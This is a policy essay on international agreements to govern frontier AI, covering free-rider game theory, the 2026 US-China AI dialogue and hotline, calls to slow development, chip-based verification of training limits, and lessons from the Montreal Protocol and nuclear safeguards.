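Each member of a group of four knows that if it left, the other three would lose by continuing, so they would stop and it would lose its gain of 0.5. In a group of five, the remaining four would still gain by continuing, so a member can leave and benefit from their restraint without restraining itself. In a world of ten states, restraint by all of them would produce a total gain of 65 units. The stable agreement of four produces only 26, of which the six outsiders get 24.

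Barrett similarly concluded that when states deal with each other repeatedly and can renegotiate, large agreements survive mostly where they achieve little more than the states would have achieved anyway.

If an agreement reserves a benefit for its members, a state that leaves a large group saves the 3.5 but loses both that benefit and the 1 unit that its own restraint was worth to it. It therefore stays if the benefit is worth more than 2.5, however many members there are. With a benefit of 3, each member of a group of ten gains 9.5, while a leaver would get 9.

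In an AI agreement, the reserved benefit could be guaranteed access to frontier models, easier licences for chips or money from a common fund. Reserving any of these conflicts with the position of the sixteen societies, which want to share AI with every country and object to exclusive circles. But if outsiders get the models, chips and money anyway, they have no reason to accept the rules. The best compromise is probably a group that admits any state willing to follow the rules and helps poor states pay for compliance. It would still withhold the benefits from some states, but only from those that refuse the rules.

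The example also treats all states alike, which describes AI poorly. Lesotho has no frontier developer to restrain, so its promise of restraint would require almost no sacrifice and protect nobody. A limit on frontier training depends mainly on the United States and China, and after them on countries where their companies could build data centres. If each state lost 1.5 from restraint instead of 3.5, the stable group would be a pair of states, because each would know that if it abandoned restraint, the other would too. The most durable agreement on training might therefore begin between only two governments.

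### Breadth against depth

Even without free riders, wide membership can weaken an agreement. Suppose five states would accept at most 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 units of restraint. A common rule of 2 units attracts all five and produces 10 units in total. A rule of 6 attracts three states and produces 18, while a rule of 10 attracts one state and produces 10. *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, 1998) uses similar reasoning to recommend starting with the most willing states, agreeing on something demanding and admitting others later.

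Michael Gilligan objected in 2004 that the trade-off exists only if every member has to accept the same rule. If each of the five states promises its own maximum, all of them join and the total is 30. A similar AI agreement could require full inspections of countries with frontier developers and only incident reports from the rest. But states would then have a reason to understate what they are willing to accept.

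The evidence does not support a simple trade-off between strict terms and wide membership either. A 2013 study of more than 200 global environmental treaties by Thomas Bernauer and colleagues found that treaties with precise obligations attracted fewer members, but those with monitoring and enforcement did not, and those offering assistance attracted considerably more. However, monitoring under most environmental treaties means that governments report on themselves, which is much easier to accept than foreign inspectors in a data centre. The finding about assistance probably applies better to AI, since most governments at the UN already ask for help with capacity.

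### What Washington and Beijing want

At the UN in September, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that he repeated this at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, but conceded that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management. His administration was negotiating with China about AI incidents in the same months, so it does not object to every international agreement on AI.

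Xi Jinping says nearly the opposite. In Shanghai in July, he asked for common rules and standards. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that he pressed for safeguards at the White House in September. China's conduct is more guarded. In Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a non-binding "blueprint for action" on military AI, but China declined to. Its draft export controls would let officials decide which foreigners may receive some of its best models. Beijing does not seem to have offered to let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres.

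As long as the United States refuses global rules, China can call for them without showing which ones it would obey. If the United States offered mutual inspections, China's response would be better evidence of its sincerity than any speech, and the United States would lose little if China refused.

### The official talks

American and Chinese officials held one formal meeting on AI under President Biden, in May 2024, and did not hold another for more than two years. The Americans described the 2024 meeting as "candid and constructive" and the Chinese as "in-depth, professional, and constructive", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), the former American official Ryan Hass called it "shambolic" because the two sides had arrived with different ideas of its purpose.

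Relations between the United States and China were strained when the talks resumed. In April 2026 the White House accused entities based mainly in China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to distil American models (Global News' *White House accuses China of theft of AI technology ahead of summit* (2026)). Trump and Xi nevertheless agreed in Beijing in May that their governments should talk about AI (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)).

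On 20 September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion. Leaving them out made agreement easier, but it also removed what China would probably most want in return for restraint. China's commerce ministry counted a session at the same round of trade talks as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade mechanism, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026).

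Days later, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, but they could not agree on a name for the dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House calling it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese government calling it the "AI Dialogue". Both governments promised another exchange by the end of November.

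Bessent wants the dialogue to cover checks on advanced models before release and human authority over consequential decisions. China's public summary listed neither, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). By 17 November the governments had not announced a date for the exchange or explained who would staff the channel, what counts as an incident, or what the recipient of a warning should do. They do not seem to have announced a separate meeting since then.

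Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should begin without a person involved (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). In 2024 Biden and Xi had made a narrower statement, about human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding would be a real advance if it held, but the Chinese account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism, and Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it will work. Requiring a person to be "involved" is also a weak standard, since an officer who approves 200 targets an hour on a computer's advice would meet it.

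The US and Chinese governments don't trust each other, but they keep talking because they share some fears. R. David Edelman, who has taken part in unofficial talks with Chinese experts for seven years, told Brookings that both countries worry about terrorists or criminals using AI for biological weapons and cyberattacks. Some motives are less cooperative. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former US officials say that talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese commentators believe Washington asked for talks because it fears losing the race. If each side thinks the other is negotiating from weakness, both may hold out for better terms.

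Trade between the United States and China offers a small example of a self-enforcing bargain. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* reports that the United States eased its controls on some AI chips while China suspended controls on rare earths and critical minerals. Each can resume its restrictions if the other does, which gives both a reason to keep the bargain. But it depends on both sides valuing future dealings, and in September they extended their trade truce by only two months, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The American concession may also be losing value. Bessent says China has ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips it is allowed to buy because it is developing its own, although he thinks those are many years behind.

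Washington tightened its rules on Chinese use of chips abroad in the week of the Shenzhen meeting. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) said this would test the détente. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Calls to slow down

At the UN in September, governments without frontier developers and the developers themselves pressed for restraint. Twenty-two countries led by Finland and Norway declared on 21 September that AI must stay under human control. The next day, António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" in his farewell address to world leaders. On 23 September Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face asked the Security Council for international cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents.

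In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the appeals on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, but wanted governments to act at once. The institute's demands include licences for AI companies, criminal liability for executives and a halt to systems that improve themselves. It also wants countries to bar companies from their markets for failing basic safety requirements. This is the only one of these measures that a country without a frontier developer could use against a foreign developer.

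More than 1,100 AI company staff had made a similar appeal in July. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, with support from Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, who opposes a general pause, proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

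Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called this "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry turns regulation to its own advantage. The criticism is partly fair for compulsory assessments, which a rich company can afford more easily than a start-up. It applies poorly to the waiting period, because a delay after a much stronger model would mostly restrain whoever was ahead.

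Competition law is another obstacle, since an agreement among rivals to produce less is normally illegal. Subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to such an agreement, the Associated Press reported. A safety defense may not help the companies much, because in 1978 the US Supreme Court refused to let engineers justify a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. But American law generally protects competitors who jointly ask the government for legislation, so a slowdown required by Congress would carry much less legal risk for them than one they arranged privately. Most of the experts in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption and preferred guidance from regulators.

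If only the United States slowed down, it would lose part of its lead, which makes Washington reluctant. A Chinese promise to slow down too would remove much of this objection, provided that Washington could verify it.

### Checking without trust

The earlier example shows how good the checks have to be. Suppose a member of a large group secretly breaks the rules and loses the reserved benefit only if the others find out. Cheating still brings it a net 2.5. Honesty pays if

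p × b ≥ 2.5

where p is the probability of detection and b the value of the reserved benefit. If b is 3, the others must catch at least 83 per cent of cheats. If b is 5, catching half is enough. Verification can therefore be imperfect as long as membership is valuable.

Chips are the most promising thing to check because large training runs need so many. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes 29,000 chips about 100 days. The chips and their cooling would use about 40 megawatts, roughly as much as 30,000 American homes, and a building like that is hard to hide from satellites and electricity companies.

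Inspectors could register each advanced chip at the factory and later visit data centres to check that the chips were where their owners had declared them to be. They could check a random sample instead of every chip. If an owner declared 100,000 chips and had secretly moved 1,000 of them, a random sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one missing chip.

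*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), by Yonadav Shavit, proposes a way to check what chips compute, which inspectors cannot learn by counting them. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights, and the developer would keep a record of the training. Inspectors could then choose a few stretches of the record at random, repeat the calculations and see whether they led from one snapshot to the next. A developer who had trained something else would have to forge a record that passed these checks.

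Human reporting could fill some gaps in verification. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) combines security features in chips and separate monitoring devices with methods such as whistleblower protection. If three independent methods each catch half of all violations, together they catch about 88 per cent. Baker and colleagues add that engineers have yet to build or stress-test some of the technology.

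Several problems remain unsolved:

- Registration at the factory would cover TSMC's chips but not those made in China, unless Beijing admitted inspectors there. Companies already own millions of chips that nobody registered.
- Developers increasingly train models by letting them attempt huge numbers of practice tasks. To an outside monitor, this looks much like serving customers.
- Any fixed limit on operations becomes weaker with time. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a run that takes 29,000 chips today would take about 3,600 in two years.
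- An inspector who can see enough to detect cheating may also see enough to steal a model.

Rival states have verified limits on other weapons without giving away technical secrets. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors spent 13 years at the gate of a Soviet, later Russian, missile factory, and their counterparts did the same in Utah. Inspectors could check the size of what left each factory without learning how to build it. No rival governments are known to have tried anything comparable with AI, so the claim that verification would work for AI rests on designs and small experiments.

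### The ozone treaty and nuclear safeguards

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the strongest precedent for a treaty that is both demanding and universal. Every UN member state has ratified it. Members may not trade the controlled chemicals with non-members, so this trade is a benefit reserved for members, as Barrett's theory requires. Developing countries got extra time to comply and, from the early 1990s, money from a common fund. The tension between inclusion and exclusion disappeared in practice because every state joined, which left no one for the trade ban to exclude.

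As in this case, an essential input to AI has few suppliers, so members of an agreement could restrict trade in chips as earlier members did in chemicals. But industry was developing substitutes for the chemicals, and the US government estimated that the benefits of cutting its own use would exceed the costs even if no other country followed. Frontier AI has no substitute, and many officials expect their countries to lose a great deal through restraint.

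Cheating was also easier to detect than a forbidden AI training run, which leaves no trace in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of a banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Others soon traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

Nuclear safeguards are a closer parallel to AI in their military stakes. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology. Inspectors measure nuclear material, seal it and film it. In 1991 they discovered that Iraq had run a secret programme alongside its declared sites, and the agency later obtained wider powers. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003, and India, Israel and Pakistan never joined it.

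| Condition | Montreal Protocol | Nuclear safeguards | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few suppliers of an essential input | Yes | Yes | Yes, for advanced chips |
| Good substitute for what members give up | Yes | Partly, in peaceful uses | No |
| Military advantage from cheating | Little | Large | Probably large |
| Signs visible from outside | Gases in the air | Particles and large plants | Buildings and electricity, but not the computation |
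| Benefit for members | Trade and a fund | Peaceful technology | Not agreed |

The IAEA, which some people want to copy for AI, mainly inspects countries without nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognised five countries as nuclear powers and did not require them to accept the same safeguards. A direct copy for AI would inspect Kenya but not the laboratories in California and Beijing. That is the reverse of what frontier AI needs, and it would not fit what the sixteen societies mean by fairness. Edelman also notes that private companies invented AI and that no state has a monopoly on it. An AI agency would have to reach those companies through their governments. It would also have to watch for copying, since a thief can send a model's weights across a border in hours, without the physical transport that uranium requires.

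### Four agreements, from easier to harder

An incident hotline is the easiest measure to agree on, and the United States and China have already agreed to one in principle. It costs almost nothing, governments reveal little by using it, and it is useful even between governments that break all their other agreements. It is also the easiest measure to extend to every country, because adding one takes little more than a contact name and a telephone number. Australia has an obvious interest in being included, since it waited 83 days for news of the Medicare breach.

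The difficulty is getting anyone to use the hotline. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary after the US Air Force shot down a Chinese balloon. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. Governments also cannot pass on what companies have not told them, so a hotline needs domestic reporting laws.

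Shared testing methods come next. Both countries want to know whether a model could help a terrorist, and they could run the same tests on public open-weight models and compare results without revealing secrets. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with such limited technical exchanges. Shared testing is harder than a hotline because a good test for dangerous knowledge contains some of that knowledge, and because a developer who knows the questions can train a model to pass. But it is still easier than the remaining two, since neither country has to give up a product or a power. Smaller countries could join by contributing tests in their own languages.

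Access guarantees would be simple to operate and would need no inspectors, because customers would notice immediately if their service stopped. By Gilabert and Lawford-Smith's definition, they may be more feasible than shared tests, since a government that really tried to keep such a promise would very probably succeed. The guarantees rank third because Washington and Beijing both gain influence from their ability to withhold models, and neither is likely to give that up without a broad exception for emergencies.

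Limits on training are the hardest to achieve. The leading developers would have to give up the most, and a single large state could defeat the limits' purpose by refusing to join. Limits also depend on verification that nobody has tested between rivals, so there is doubt about both whether governments want them and whether they would work. A joint waiting period like Amodei's would be a more modest start than a permanent ceiling. It would last only months, and a side that suspected cheating could resume training without having lost much.

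Limits on training might be easier to agree on if governments negotiated them together with access guarantees. Countries that hosted no forbidden training and admitted inspectors to their data centres would get secure access to the best models, which is close to the bargain that brought most of the world into the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That access would have to be very valuable, and each new cheap open-weight model from China makes it less so. China would therefore have to be part of the bargain from the start.
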